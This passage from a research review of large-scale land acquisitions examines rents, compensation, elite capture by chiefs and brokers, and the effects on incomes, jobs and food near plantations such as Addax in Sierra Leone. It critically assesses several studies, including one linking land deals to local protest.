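After the 2015 cutback, farmers could plant short-lived crops, but not oil palms or other tree crops, on land the company was holding in reserve. In 2019 they reported that company officials had begun to drive them off. The company could keep land idle for about $12 a hectare in case it wanted to expand, while local families went without the harvests.

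The rent review was due in 2017 but did not end until May 2019. A lawyer from the state legal aid board represented the landowners this time, and the company offered $14 a hectare, about 13% more than in 2010. US consumer prices had risen by about 17%, so the offer was a small cut in real terms. The company said it could pay the rent only after the parties had signed. According to Saffa, pressure from officials and some families' need for cash hurried the landowners into an agreement whose final text was still not public in 2020. Reviews can go better, as at another Sierra Leonean investment where Namati (2024), a legal aid group, reported a 17% rise for landowners.

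A higher rent is worth little if the tenant does not pay it. In 2020, when the pandemic hurt ethanol sales, Sunbird asked to pay only half of the year's rent, and it paid that half in September. Elsewhere in Sierra Leone, villagers protested in April 2025 because an agroforestry firm had not paid their 2024 rent (Care Times, *Maconteh communities protest over unpaid land leases by agroforestry firm*, 2025). A 5% chance each year that payments would stop for good would cut the expected present value of a $12 annual rent from $119 to about $76.

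Landowners might recover their fields after a default, but not quickly. Addax's draft allowed the chiefdom to retake the land only if at least $15,000 in rent was 21 days overdue and the company then failed to remedy the default within three months of a formal notice.

### Who goes unpaid

People who use land without owning it risk receiving no compensation. The Land Matrix record describes Addax's compensation as going to chiefs and landowners, "not necessarily the land users". A tenant could lose the field that fed the household while the landlord collected rent from the company. Payments for standing crops could help the tenant for one season but would not replace later harvests.

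Women do much of the farming in Sierra Leone but rarely own land under customary law. The Oakland Institute, a research and campaign group, warned that women who lost fields to Addax would therefore get no rent. Baxter found that the head of the landowning family decided whether to share the money. Some former land users on each of the three leases in the study said they had received nothing for their farms.

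Herders and people who gather wild products are even harder to compensate, because they have no single plot of their own. DAI reports that Addax moved nine households of pastoralists, the one exception to its policy against resettlement. The company paid community representatives for communal wild trees, but villagers also relied on the bush for firewood, medicinal plants, game and building materials, many of which they now had to buy or do without. *Local perceptions and vertical perspectives of a large scale land acquisition project* (2016), a field study of the Addax project, found that the loss of natural resources and the lack of jobs mostly affected groups that were already vulnerable. Addax disputed that people were worse off, citing its own household surveys.

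The sociologist Michael Cernea, who worked on resettlement at the World Bank, developed a checklist in the 1990s that covers much of what these payments miss. It names eight risks for people who lose their land or homes to a project:

- landlessness
- joblessness
- homelessness
- marginalisation, as families slide down the economic and social scale
- food insecurity
- more illness and death
- loss of access to common land and resources
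- the break-up of social ties

Of the risks Cernea identified for displaced people, payments for land and houses deal directly with only landlessness and homelessness. He argued that compensation for lost assets cannot by itself restore people's livelihoods, and that projects should also pay for new land, jobs and services and share their gains with the people they displace.

The checklist is based largely on cases of forced resettlement, such as those caused by dams, and fits Makeni imperfectly because nearly everyone there stayed in their homes. It does not put a price on any of the risks, but it helps identify losses that a valuer would miss. In Rothonka, a village about 200 metres from the factory, a chief told residents at Christmas 2018 to move within three days. The company later dropped the idea of relocation, but by then some residents had put off repairing their houses and investing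 in their farms.

The palm oil company in Baxter's study that paid $2 a hectare also promised 5% of its net profit to a community fund. The fund gets nothing if the company never makes a profit, so a profit share is a poor substitute for a decent rent.

### Cash or land

There is little evidence on how people near Makeni spent their compensation. DAI mentions waste, theft, fraudulent claims and the exclusion of women, but gives no figures for how common these problems were.

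A randomised trial of cash grants to poor households in Kenya, which Johannes Haushofer and Jeremy Shapiro published in 2016, provides better evidence on lump sums. Households that received the money all at once were more likely to spend it on durable goods, while those that received monthly instalments were more likely to have enough food. The grants did not noticeably raise spending on alcohol or tobacco. These results give reason to doubt that poor families usually waste a windfall. But the Kenyan households still had their land, whereas a family that has sold its fields must live on the money until it finds other income.

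A young couple who want to open a shop or move to the city may have more use for cash than for another field, and cash paid up front does not depend on the company surviving for 50 years. Cash works best where people can buy land or find steady work. Where they can do neither, a replacement field is safer, as long as it has similar soil and water and the project does not take it from another family that uses it.

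Addax offered a partial version of land for land. It prepared a communal rice field near each village that had leased out land, and planned for 0.143 hectares per person, enough for about 100 kilograms of rice a year. In 2013 the scheme covered 39 villages and 1,858 hectares. The fields replaced some of the staple food, but not the fruit trees, cassava and fallow land that families had also used. Saffa cites research that found the company's calorie baseline was half of what the UN's food and agriculture agency recommends. The company planned to help with ploughing and supplies for only three years, and farmers worried about keeping up yields after that.

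Where people seldom sell land, it seems best to offer families a replacement field by default and let them choose cash instead after seeing the field. Paying the cash in instalments into an account that both spouses control would reduce the risk that one person spends or loses it all. Tenants and herders would need a separate offer, because only people on the list of owners can choose between land and cash.

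## How local and national elites capture the gains

Elite capture is the diversion of a deal's gains to chiefs, officials, politicians or well-connected investors. It can leave villagers poorer even when the investor pays a fair price. It can also lower the price, since a chief or minister who profits privately from a deal has less reason to bargain hard for everyone else.

### Brokers and signatories

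People who hear about a project early can make themselves its brokers. In Ghana, company officials often arrive with a local person who has already won over the chief and elders. *Commodification of family lands and the changing dynamics of access in Ghana* (Gyapong, 2021) describes how one broker helped SG Sustainable Oils Ghana lease 3,715 hectares near Brewaniase, in the east of the country, for an oil palm plantation. The broker was an influential politician and large-scale oil palm farmer who also held a management post in a government programme to expand the crop. He knew where to find suitable land that no company had taken, persuaded the families to agree and negotiated the terms.

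Families control the land around Brewaniase, and the paramount chief has little say over it. The family representatives kept him out of the details and needed only his endorsement of a lease they had already signed. Most of them had other family land to farm. The few who would lose all their fields objected at first but gave in. Family heads then used their control of the rent and compensation to increase their income and influence, at the expense of some smallholders, sharecroppers, migrants, women and young people. Even when a chief has little part in a deal, a few other people can capture the gains if they can sign for everyone.

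Elsewhere in Ghana, chiefs have much more control. About 80% of the country is land that a chief's office holds in trust for the community, called "stool land" after the chief's ceremonial seat. *The Effects of Large-Scale Land Acquisitions on Households in Rural Communities* (Lanz, 2020) traces this power partly to British colonial rule. Colonial officials wrote chiefs' claims to land into law and weakened the councils of elders and other groups that had limited chiefs' power.

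Ghanaian law now limits what chiefs may keep. A state office is supposed to collect the rent, deduct 10% for its costs and give 55% of the rest to the district assembly, 25% to the stool and 20% to the traditional authority. The families who farmed the land get no direct share. Most chiefs have resisted the system, and some hire their own surveyors to keep all the proceeds.

*Land Grabbing, the State and Chiefs* (Lanz, Gerber and Haller, 2018) reports that investors in Ghana generally negotiate directly with chiefs and often bypass the state. It concludes that people close to the customary elite are most likely to benefit and those with the least secure customary rights are most likely to lose. National politicians may be reluctant to interfere because chiefs can sway voters. Lanz reports that the government spent $37.5 million on vehicles for chiefs in 2015 in return for their support in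 the 2016 election.

### Empty land, forged deeds and friendly concessions

Officials don't need anyone's signature if they can classify the land as unused. *The Dispossessed* (Dries, 2026), a study of land deals across Africa, describes how a state farming company in Tanzania forced tens of thousands of Barabaig herders off the Basotu Plains in the 1970s and 1980s to make way for wheat. The government had classed the land as unoccupied because the Barabaig moved their animals from pasture to pasture.

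In Brazil, fraudulent claims to public land are common enough to have their own name, *grilagem*. The word comes from *grilo* (cricket), because forgers supposedly shut new deeds in a box with crickets to make them look old. Today a claimant can enter public forest in the rural environmental registry, which relies on landholders' own declarations. An entry can make the land look private to a buyer or support an application for a title, even though it does not confer ownership.

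Genuine titles may not protect a community's land either. In Honduras, the Garífuna community of Cristales and Río Negro has held titles to its ancestral land for more than a century. Transparency International's *Garífuna lands seized for palm oil ahead of COP30* reports that companies have seized communal land there anyway, and attributes this to corruption and the weak rule of law.

Politicians can also obtain land for their own businesses. Cambodian law limits a land concession to 10,000 hectares and forbids one person from holding several that add up to more. In 2006, the government granted two adjoining sugar concessions in Koh Kong province to companies part-owned by Ly Yong Phat, a senator from the ruling party. Each concession was just under the limit, but together they covered about 19,000 hectares. Hundreds of families said they had lost farmland.

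### Rent, jobs and resale

Elites can also capture gains after the contract takes effect. A chiefdom council that receives part of the rent, as in the Addax lease, may spend it without showing villagers the accounts. Whoever recommends workers to the company can favour relatives or demand a payment for each job. *Land Deals and Social Fabrics* (Leibik and Wegenast 2020) cites research on a contract farming scheme that selected a few influential household members while poorer people lost land.

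Resale can completely hide the diversion of money from farmers. Suppose an official learns that a company wants a site, buys 100 hectares from farmers at $200 a hectare and sells the land to the company for $1,000 a hectare. The company has paid $100,000, which may appear in its accounts as a fair price, but the farmers have received only $20,000.

No good estimate exists of how often any of this happens, because bribes and front companies rarely appear in records of land deals. Researchers can measure some of the results. For instance, *Large-scale land acquisitions exacerbate local farmland inequalities in Tanzania* (2023) found that the deals had made local landholdings more unequal. But inequality can grow without anyone diverting money, if some households lose more land than others. Dries tried another indirect measure, whether people protest more after a deal.

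### Protests near 1,391 African deals

Places with the soil, water and roads that investors want also tend to have more people and more protests, so comparing deal sites with the rest of the country would be misleading. Dries instead compared 1,107 deals that went into operation with 284 that failed or that investors abandoned, across 38 African countries. He left out another 67 failed deals with evidence of local resistance, because including them would have made the comparison sites unusually prone to unrest.

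The method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in affected places with the change in similar unaffected places. Dries counted the protests and riots within 50 km of each site every year from 1997 to 2025, using a database of political violence and protest called ACLED. He then estimated how many there would have been without the deal:

Expected protests = the site's usual level + the country's departure from normal that year

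He estimated both parts only from failed deals and from the years before successful deals entered negotiation. If a site usually has 0.9 protests a year and unrest across the country adds 0.5 that year, the predicted number is 1.4. If three protests take place, he attributes the other 1.6 to the deal.

On average, the implemented deals led to about 1.48 more protests and riots a year, a 158% increase over the base of 0.94. The rise began only after negotiations started and lasted for the ten years Dries tracked.

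The effect was larger for domestic investors and for land that had belonged to communities or the state:

| Type of deal | Compared with | Extra protests and riots a year |
|---|---|---|
| All deals | Failed deals | 1.48 |
| Domestic investors | Failed deals | 1.79 |
| Foreign investors | Failed deals | 1.40 |
| All deals | Deals made 5–10 years later | 1.36 |
| Community or Indigenous land | Deals made 5–10 years later | 3.62 |
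| State land | Deals made 5–10 years later | 2.11 |

The rows adjust for slightly different factors, so small differences between them mean little. For the two types of land, Dries had to use later deals as the comparison because fewer than 20 failed deals had clear information on the previous owner. He also found that food crops accounted for most of the increase, while biofuels and other non-food crops had no similar effect.

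Dries thinks domestic investors provoke more unrest than foreign ones because they know which district officials and chiefs to approach, and can more easily get the state to enforce a lease. Domestic investors also face less scrutiny from international lenders and campaign groups. People often use community and state land without holding papers for it, and a commercial food farm may take the fields and pastures that fed them. Dries concludes that the main problem is capture by domestic elites rather than the foreign "land grab" that dominated the early debate.

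### Does the study show elite capture?

The estimated gap between domestic and foreign investors is 0.39 protests a year, but it is uncertain. If the two estimates are independent, their published margins of error imply a 95% range from about −0.2 to 1.0, which includes zero. The domestic estimate also relies on only 45 failed deals for comparison. Dries inferred from separate results for investors, crops and land that the worst combination was domestic investors growing food on community or state land. He did not estimate the effect of that combination directly.

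The way deals enter the data could also exaggerate the domestic effect. Dries took his deals from the Land Matrix, whose coverage of domestic investors is patchy, so a domestic deal may be in the data because people protested and a journalist wrote about it. Quiet domestic deals would then be missing, making the average domestic deal look more contentious than it is.

Nationality is a poor proxy for political connections. Dries counts a deal as domestic only if all the parent investors come from the host country, so an ordinary local business is grouped with a minister's company. A joint venture between a politician and a foreign firm counts as foreign, as would a foreign company that relied on a local politician to win over the landowners.

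Another concern is that the failed deals differed from the implemented ones from the start. The failed deals were larger, with a median size of 11,950 hectares compared with 3,600. More of them involved foreign investors (84% compared with 61%) and biofuels (35% compared with 8%). The implemented deals were in more populated areas, which already had more protests nearby (0.70 a year compared with 0.24).

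Constant differences like these do not bias the method by themselves, but they do if protests grow in proportion to their starting level. Suppose protests tripled everywhere for reasons unrelated to land. They would rise by 1.40 a year near the implemented deals and by 0.48 near the failed ones, and the difference of 0.92 would appear as an effect of the deals. Dries found no clear sign that the two groups were diverging before negotiations began, which makes this bias less likely but does not rule it out.

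Several checks support a real effect. Comparing early deals with later successful ones, which leaves out failed deals, gives a similar result. So does using only the 83 failures with positive evidence of a cause other than local resistance (1.28). The extra protests are also concentrated near the sites. Dries's estimates imply about 0.31 more protests a year per 1,000 square kilometres within 25 km, but only 0.05 more between 50 and 75 km.

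Other checks give the finding less support. Most sites are near several others, so the same protest can count towards more than one deal. Allowing for this overlap gives a 95% range of roughly 0.3 to 2.7 extra protests a year. When Dries dated each deal from the start of operations instead of negotiations, the estimate fell to 0.98 and, after allowing for overlap, was no longer clearly different from zero. An older statistical method, which can give misleading results when deals start in different years, gave an estimate of 0.56, which was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

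Protest is also an indirect measure of loss. The median implemented deal takes up less than half a percent of a circle with a 50 km radius, which covers about 7,850 square kilometres and is home to more than 900,000 people on average. ACLED's totals include protests about fuel prices, elections or plantation wages, and Dries did not separate out those about land. On the other hand, people who fear the police may lose their fields without protesting. De Juan, Geissel and colleagues (2022), in *Large-Scale Land Deals and Social Conflict*, point to deals with no discernible effect on conflict, but people may still have lost out in those deals.

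Land deals in Africa probably increase local protest, though by how much is uncertain. The evidence linking these protests to elite capture is weaker. Dries's results are consistent with capture, but people would also protest if an investor with no political connections took their land and paid too little. Showing capture would require evidence of who owned the companies, who received the payments and what those people did to help the deal through.

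### Trust, news coverage and votes

Dries looked for such a link in surveys by Afrobarometer, an African polling network. Near implemented deals, the share of people who had contacted a traditional leader in the past year fell by 8.3 percentage points relative to areas near failed deals. Trust in traditional leaders fell by 0.049 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dries suggests that villagers blamed their chiefs either for failing to stop the deal or for helping with it, though only helping would count as capture.

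Leibik and Wegenast had found almost no change in trust in chiefs. Their study, published by the research lab AidData, compared about 27,000 Afrobarometer respondents living within 50 km of a land deal with similar people elsewhere. People near a deal trusted local councils, courts, relatives and neighbours less. About 15% said most people can be trusted, compared with 20% of the others. But on a scale from 0 to 3, their trust in chiefs was only about 0.02 lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Dries's result is equivalent to about 0.15 on the same scale.

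The two studies used different comparison groups, and Dries had more recent surveys. Leibik and Wegenast matched people on age, education and living conditions, but matching cannot remove every difference between places that attract investors and places that do not. *Grabbed trust?* (Wegenast, Richetta and colleagues, 2022), a revised version of their study, used a stronger design with about 71,000 respondents in 33 countries. It confirmed that trust between people fell, especially trust in relatives. The fall appeared among women but not clearly among men.

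Even that finding has a counterexample. An experiment by Khadjavi, Sipangule and Thiele, reported in *Social Capital and Large-Scale Agricultural Investments*, found more trust in villages near large farms than in villages farther away.

Dries's evidence from the media is weak. News articles about property rights, corruption and agriculture became more common near implemented deals, but the news data start in 2015. At least half of the deals had entered negotiations by 2009, so most have no earlier coverage for comparison. A large new farm would also attract more articles about agriculture even if nobody had a grievance.

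In national legislative elections, the opposition's vote share rose by 10 percentage points near implemented deals and turnout rose by 8.8 points, while the incumbents' share barely changed. Dries interprets this as new voters coming out against the status quo, but the results are suggestive at best. Vote shares must add up to 100%, so the opposition could not gain 10 points in the same elections unless someone else lost them. The averages seem to come from different sets of elections. Only 36% of the constituencies near implemented deals had any data from before the deal, and the turnout figures include just 45 results from areas near failed deals.

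### Rival families in Sierra Leone

People can respect a chief who exploits them, so trust may be the wrong thing to measure. Acemoglu, Reed and Robinson (2014), in *Chiefs*, studied what happens when chiefs in Sierra Leone have more rivals. Local notables elect each paramount chief for life, but only members of ruling families that the British recognised in colonial times can stand. The quarter of chiefdoms with the fewest ruling families have 1.8 on average, and the quarter with the most have 7.7. Where there are more families, a candidate needs more allies, and a family that governs badly is more likely to lose the next election.

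Chiefdoms with more ruling families were better off. Moving from the bottom quarter to the top by number of families was associated with a 7-percentage-point rise in literacy, from a base of 37%, and a 2.3-point rise in employment outside farming, from a base of 11%. Rice farmers were also about 8 points less likely to have needed the chief's permission to use their land. Most of the benefit came from the first few rival families.

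Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the number of families was largely a historical accident. It could depend on whether a chief had a male heir or how many leaders an invading war party had, and it was unrelated to how much tax the colonial government expected from each area around 1900. Chiefdoms with more families were slightly closer to the railway and large towns, but the education results held up when the researchers accounted for this. They did not study land leases, so their evidence on capture in land deals is indirect.

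Chiefs with fewer rivals were more respected. People in their chiefdoms were more likely to favour respecting authority over questioning leaders, and they went to more community meetings. Acemoglu and colleagues think this is because people who depend on a chief's favours have good reason to stay close to him. One chief, asked whether he could influence how people voted, replied, "if I say left they go left". High trust could therefore be a sign of capture, and a fall in trust after a land deal might mean people have become more willing to criticise their chief.

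Having several people in charge does not by itself stop elites from capturing the gains. The Brewaniase deal involved 15 family representatives, yet women, young people and sharecroppers still lost out. They had little influence over the representatives and no easy way to replace them. Competition seems most likely to limit capture when the people who stand to lose land have a say in who represents them.

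### When a broker is worth the fee

Chiefs and brokers can also get people a better deal. In *The Paradox of Traditional Chiefs in Democratic Africa* (2015), Kate Baldwin argues that chiefs can effectively bring schools, wells and other services to their areas because they expect to stay in office for life, live among the people they represent and have contacts in government. The village authorities in Laos who bargained down the rubber company's claim did better than most families could have done alone.

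Suppose a company offers 100 families an annual rent of $5 a hectare, and each accepts because refusing alone would achieve nothing. A chief who can withhold the whole site might get $12 a hectare, keep $2 and pass on $10. The chief has taken a sixth of the rent, but the families receive twice as much as before. Whether the $2 is a loss to them depends on what they would have received with no one to bargain for them.

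The same chief could also report a rent of $6 and keep the other $6. The families would still get a dollar more than the original offer, and might even be grateful. They can tell whether the chief took a reasonable fee or stole from them only if they know what the company paid.

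## What happened to incomes, jobs and food afterwards

Rent and compensation are only part of how a land deal affects a family's income. A family that gives up a field loses its harvests, and perhaps the firewood and game from the fallow beside it. Someone in the family may get a job on the plantation. Neighbours might copy the company's methods or buy seed from its suppliers, but they may also have to pay more for hired workers. If the company grows maize for the local market, food could become cheaper, which would help families that buy maize and hurt those that sell it. Kleemann and Thiele (2014), in *Rural Welfare Implications of Large-scale Land Acquisitions in Africa*, set out a theory in which the result depends on the size of the compensation, the jobs on offer and how much nearby farmers learn.

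Researchers have measured wages and farm income much better than food prices. Lay and colleagues knew of no study that had tested whether large farms lower local crop prices, and most deals are for export crops anyway.

### Why a simple comparison can mislead

Comparing villages near a plantation with villages farther away can mismeasure the plantation's effect, because the villages that investors choose may have been richer from the start.

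In 2010, before the Addax sugar cane plantation in Sierra Leone started, households in the villages that later leased land to Addax had cash incomes of about $36 a month, compared with $13 in the villages that did not. If a plantation cut the first figure to $25 and left the second unchanged, a survey taken afterwards would find that incomes were $12 a month higher in the plantation villages, even though incomes there had fallen by $11.

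Bottazzi and colleagues (2018) interviewed 592 people in 34 villages that had leased land to Addax and 290 people in 21 villages that had not. They matched similar respondents and found higher incomes and food spending near the plantation. But they had no data from before it opened, so the difference may already have existed. *Local Economy effects of Large-Scale Agricultural Investments* (Hofman, Mokuwa and colleagues, 2020) used data from before the opening and found that incomes had fallen.

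### Three surveys around Addax

At Addax's request, a team from the University of Cape Town surveyed all 4,233 households in 78 villages in 2010. Addax began work in 41 of these villages. It had also considered the others, but dropped most of them because they were too far from the Rokel river to irrigate. Local farmers rely on rain, so distance from the river should make little difference to their harvests. In his thesis, *Development Aid, FDI and Environmental Protection in Africa*, Hofman (2020) treats this split between villages as a natural experiment, in which circumstances divide similar places into two groups much as a lottery would.

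The Cape Town team returned in 2012, and a team from Njala University in Sierra Leone carried out a third survey in 2015. Hofman and colleagues could follow 3,155 respondents from 2010 to 2012 and 628 from 2010 to 2015. They compared the changes over time in the two groups of villages, a method called difference-in-differences.

By 2012, total cash income in the plantation villages had fallen by about 0.4 standard deviations relative to the comparison villages. If incomes followed a bell curve, a fall of that size would take a household from the middle of the distribution to about the 34th percentile. Excluding company payments, income fell by more than 0.6 standard deviations. Access to farmland fell by 5 percentage points, and by 7 points in the 2015 survey. Households that lost access to land saw their income fall by about 0.8 standard deviations.

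Hofman and colleagues think the main cause was a shortage of farm workers. Addax needed the most labour between February and April, when villagers were clearing and planting their own fields. In 2015, 87% of farmers said hired labour had become more expensive since the company arrived. Among the comparison villages, incomes were 0.39 standard deviations higher for every extra 2.6 kilometres from the plantation, which supports this explanation. It also suggests that the plantation hurt some of these villages, in which case the main estimate understates the loss.

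About 40% of households in the plantation villages had a member who worked for Addax at some point, for 14 months on average. Between 2010 and 2015, these households' incomes rose by 0.34 standard deviations relative to their neighbours', and they acquired more livestock and household goods. They may still have been worse off than they would have been without the plantation. If the average fall in income was still 0.4 standard deviations in 2015, incomes fell by about 0.54 in households without a worker and about 0.20 in households with one, so the jobs would have reduced the loss but not eliminated it.

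Inequality within the villages increased, as one would expect if only some households had wages to replace what they lost. Men also got most of the work. In the survey by Bottazzi and colleagues, the plantation employed 19% of men and 2% of women.

The study by Hofman and colleagues is better evidence that the typical household lost income than that the villages' total earnings fell. They converted incomes to a scale that works much like a logarithm, so that a few very high incomes would not dominate the results. On such a scale, a fall from $30 to $15 counts as much as a rise from $30 to $60. If ten households each earned $30, and six then fell to $15 while four rose to $60, their total income would grow from $300 to $330, but the average on a logarithmic scale would fall by the equivalent of 13%. Lay and colleagues, citing a 2019 version of the study, put the fall in average income at about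 10%, but the result is in standard deviations, which does not translate neatly into a percentage.

The plantation villages also depended more on farming, which provided 80% of their income in 2010 compared with 60% elsewhere, so a bad farming year would have hurt them more even without Addax. Satellite images show similar vegetation around both groups of villages throughout the period, which makes a local crop failure unlikely but cannot rule out a fall in crop prices. A quarter of the original respondents were missing in 2012. The income result holds under moderate assumptions about how they fared, but not under the most extreme ones.

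Addax paid for the 2015 survey, under a contract that guaranteed the researchers' independence. The company had little to gain from the result, so bias in its favour seems unlikely. The survey is probably the strongest household study of a single African land deal.

### Did people have enough to eat?

The evidence on food is less clear than on income. Yengoh and Armah (2015) reported that the number of farmers growing food crops around Addax had fallen by about 20% and that people felt less secure about food. Bottazzi and colleagues found the opposite, that people near the plantation spent more on food and felt more confident about it. Hofman and colleagues, who could account for earlier differences, found that food shortages were 10 percentage points less common in 2012 but saw no clear effect by 2015. Before the plantation came, almost everyone in the area went short of food for part of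 the year.

Perhaps incomes could fall without more hunger because cash income leaves out the food families grow for themselves. A household might sell less rice but eat the same amount. Plantation workers were about 4 percentage points more likely than their neighbours to report a food shortage, perhaps because they had less time to farm.

The way a company pays people may matter as much as the amount. In Madagascar, Fitawek and colleagues (2020) compared employees of a large farm with households growing barley under contract on their own land. The employees had fewer hungry months, probably because they received wages weekly or monthly, while the barley growers received a lump sum. The barley growers had more varied diets because they still had land for other crops.

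### Workers, neighbours and contract farmers

People who get plantation jobs are usually better off than their neighbours. On a sugar plantation in Malawi, Herrmann and Grote (2015) found that 10% of workers' households lived in extreme poverty, compared with 50% of similar households without a plantation worker. *Large-scale agricultural investments and smallholder welfare* (Herrmann, 2017) surveyed 516 households around sugar and rice projects in Tanzania and found that income per person was higher among plantation workers, but total household income was not clearly different. Both studies used surveys taken after the investment, so some of the gap may have existed before it.

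The direction of that bias is hard to predict. *Evaluating the impact of large-scale agricultural investments on household food security* (Fitawek and Hendriks, 2021) found that employees in Kenya, Madagascar and Mozambique tended to come from larger households that had less land and fewer animals and were headed by younger migrant men. These households may have been poorer to begin with, which would make the jobs look less valuable than they are. If companies hire the healthiest and best-connected applicants, the bias will run the other way.

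The best results for workers come from export vegetables in Senegal. Van den Broeck, Swinnen and Maertens (2017) surveyed the same households in 2006 and 2013, as the industry grew. Jobs in the industry raised incomes by about 30% in the poorer half of the population and by 53% in the poorest tenth. Vegetables need a lot of labour per hectare, so the industry can employ many people without taking much land.

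CIRAD's *Senegal* reports that 77% of the country's land deals were for biofuels, while projects that included food crops made up only 8% of the contracted area. Every concluded deal included land that smallholders had previously used.

Workers have gained less from oil palm in Liberia. Jobs on two plantations there brought modest wage increases but no significant improvement in household spending, assets or food security, and inequality rose slightly. *Agricultural land deals in Liberia undermine local households' access to lands* (Jung and Akinyemi, 2022) compared affected and unaffected households in a 2018 survey and found that concessions for palm oil, rubber and cocoa had reduced access to farmland and forest.

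Farmers who live near a large farm but do not work there may benefit by learning from it. In Zambia, smallholders' maize yields rose by about 20% in areas where large farms opened, but those with less than 1.4 hectares saw no gain, so the poorest farmers benefited least. In Mozambique, Deininger and Xia (2016) found that smallholders within 25 or 50 km of new large farms used more improved methods, animal traction and inputs. They did not cultivate more land, sell more of their crops or find more work off the farm.

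Lay and colleagues describe the overall effect on neighbouring grain farmers as moderately positive, but report few new jobs. A farmer with one hectare can copy a planting date or a seed variety but has little use for a combine harvester.

Some investors instead buy crops from farmers who keep their land, an arrangement known as contract farming. A contract can provide seed, fertiliser and credit as well as a buyer. The effect on farmers depends on the terms. In Ghana, Benso Oil Palm Plantation offered only a fixed annual price and regular collection, and farmers' production hardly changed. Twifo Oil Palm Plantation also supplied inputs on credit, and its farmers used more inputs and became more productive.

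*Vallée du fleuve Sénégal* (Camara, 2026) describes a study of rice growers in northern Senegal in which contract farming raised household wealth by 287%. Gains are usually much smaller. Across six other countries, Meemken and Bellemare (2020) found that households with contracts had incomes about 10% higher than comparable households, and gains of 25% to 30% in two of the countries accounted for most of that average. Even if the Senegalese figure is right, it is evidence for buying farmers' rice rather than taking over their fields. Only 15% of the concluded deals in the Land Matrix include any contract farming.

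### Oil palm in Indonesia, and soya in Brazil

Indonesia provides the strongest evidence that large plantations can reduce poverty. Edwards (2019) estimated that the palm oil boom lifted about 2.6 million people there out of poverty. Local farmers could copy the plantations because oil palm depends mainly on manual work and is profitable on a small plot. Smallholders now have more than 40% of the country's oil palm area. The estimate includes the effects of their farms, so the reduction in poverty cannot be credited to land acquisitions alone.

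Some communities were much better placed than others to profit from the oil palm boom. *Does Oil Palm Agriculture Help Alleviate Poverty* (Santika and colleagues, 2019) compared villages in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo. Well-being improved in villages already experienced with plantation crops, but got worse in poorer villages that had lived by subsistence farming and gathering. Newer plantations in West Kalimantan have brought rural households no gain, or a loss. They have also harmed the mental health of Indigenous people, mainly because clearing the forest cut them off from places with spiritual and cultural meaning.

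Results also differ between Laos and Cambodia. In Laos, poverty fell faster between 2005 and 2015 in villages with land deals than in other villages. The fall was largest where rubber companies worked closely with smallholders and in remote areas with little competition for land. However, the deals may not explain the difference in trends between villages, because investors tended to choose accessible places that might have grown anyway. In Cambodia, Anti (2021) found that household spending fell near land deals and that people moved from farming for themselves to working for others, with little sign of additional employment.

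Bustos, Caprettini and Ponticelli (2016) studied genetically engineered soya in Brazil, where it raised potential yields much more in some municipalities than in others because of their soil and weather. The new seeds reduced the need for farm labour, and industry grew where potential yields rose most. The study is about a technology rather than land deals, but soya is a major crop in the Land Matrix data. Workers who lose farm jobs are more likely to find other work in a country that already has factories than in rural Sierra Leone.

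### Jobs per hectare

How many people a plantation employs depends largely on the crop. The figures below come from examples and estimates that Lay and colleagues collected. Where the figures do not separate permanent from temporary jobs, the first column shows the total.

| Crop and place | Jobs per 100 hectares | Additional temporary jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Roses, including processing, eastern and southern Africa | 1,700 | 200 |
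| Vegetables, eastern and southern Africa | 210 | 225 |
| Average smallholder farm, same countries | 150–200 | – |
| Sugar cane, cut by hand | 70 | – |
| Coffee, Uganda | 48 | 150 |
| Sugar cane, cut by machine | 15 | – |
| Soya, partly mechanised, India | 14 | – |
| Oil palm, Sierra Leone | 12 | – |
| Sorghum, Ethiopia | 1.2 | 370 |
| Soya, Brazil | 1 | – |
| Wheat, Ethiopia | 0.4 | 130 |
| Timber, Liberia | 0.06 | – |

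A temporary job may last only a few weeks, so 370 seasonal workers on a sorghum farm might do less work in a year than 50 permanent ones. The coffee, oil palm and timber figures each come from a single company. Addax employed about 3,500 people at its peak in 2014, or 15 for every 100 hectares it then leased, and half of them had fixed-term contracts.

Most plantations employ far fewer people than small farms would on the same area of cultivated land. But this comparison overstates the loss of work where farmers leave much of their land fallow. If a family cultivates one hectare in eight each year, two jobs per cultivated hectare amount to only 25 jobs per 100 hectares of cultivated and fallow land combined. That is still more than on the oil palm plantation, but fewer than on a sugar estate where workers cut the cane by hand. Job counts also leave out what people gather from the fallow land.

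Lay and colleagues estimated how many jobs all concluded deals could create if investors planted the whole contracted area. Oil palm could provide close to a million jobs worldwide, and sugar cane another 300,000 in Latin America. But in most countries, the deals would employ less than 0.5% of the workforce. In sub-Saharan Africa, some 375 million young people are expected to start looking for work between 2015 and 2030, and plantations could employ only a small share of them.

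Pay and job security vary as much as the number of jobs. Around Nanyuki in Kenya, where large farms grow roses and vegetables all year, 82% of workers had permanent jobs, and about half the permanent contracts included benefits such as health insurance. But the farms paid about 320 shillings a day, less than the 420 that people earned in local work outside farming. A maize and essential oils company in southern Madagascar paid about twice the local alternative, but 79% of its workers were temporary. About 15% of households interviewed there had tried and failed to get a job.

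Women's share of the work also depends on the crop. Women held 71% of permanent jobs on Ethiopian flower farms, compared with 34% in an average Ethiopian firm. Harvesting oil palm is heavy work, and companies mostly hire men for it. In Tanzania, households headed by women tended to be worse off in communities with large farms, though the farms may not have been the cause.

### What unplanted and failed projects leave behind

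People who estimate future jobs usually assume that the investor will plant the land. By 2020, between 30% and 73% of the land under contract was in production, according to Lay and colleagues. The range is wide because only 589 of the 1,099 operating deals had information on the area planted. The lower figure includes little beyond this reported area, while the higher one is the share if all the land in every operating deal was in production. A narrower range in the same report, 25% to 45%, seems to leave out land with no known starting date.

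In Latin America, investors were using up to 79% of the contracted area, much of which had already been commercial farmland. The highest estimate for sub-Saharan Africa was 39%, and researchers could confirm only that about 5% was in use. If an oil palm company employs 12 people per 100 planted hectares but plants only 39% of its land, it provides fewer than five jobs per 100 hectares under contract. Whether the unplanted land is a loss depends on whether local people can still farm it.

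Jatropha deals failed more often than deals for any other major crop. Of the 151 deals that included jatropha, 73 (48%) failed, compared with 20% for sugar cane, 12% for oil palm and 4% for rubber. Promoters had overestimated yields and underestimated the cost of running plantations in places without good roads or reliable public services. Nolte (2020) found that failure was also more common in large projects and on land that smallholders or herders had used. Foreign firms' projects failed more often than those with domestic investors, who may have known the area better.

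A project that fails early can do less damage than a plantation that operates for decades, especially if nobody has cleared the land. If it fails later, families can be left with neither their old income nor their wages, because they may have sold their animals, lost their fruit trees or let their farming contacts lapse while they were employed. People who have resumed farming on abandoned biofuel land in Ghana risk having to leave again if someone buys the leases.

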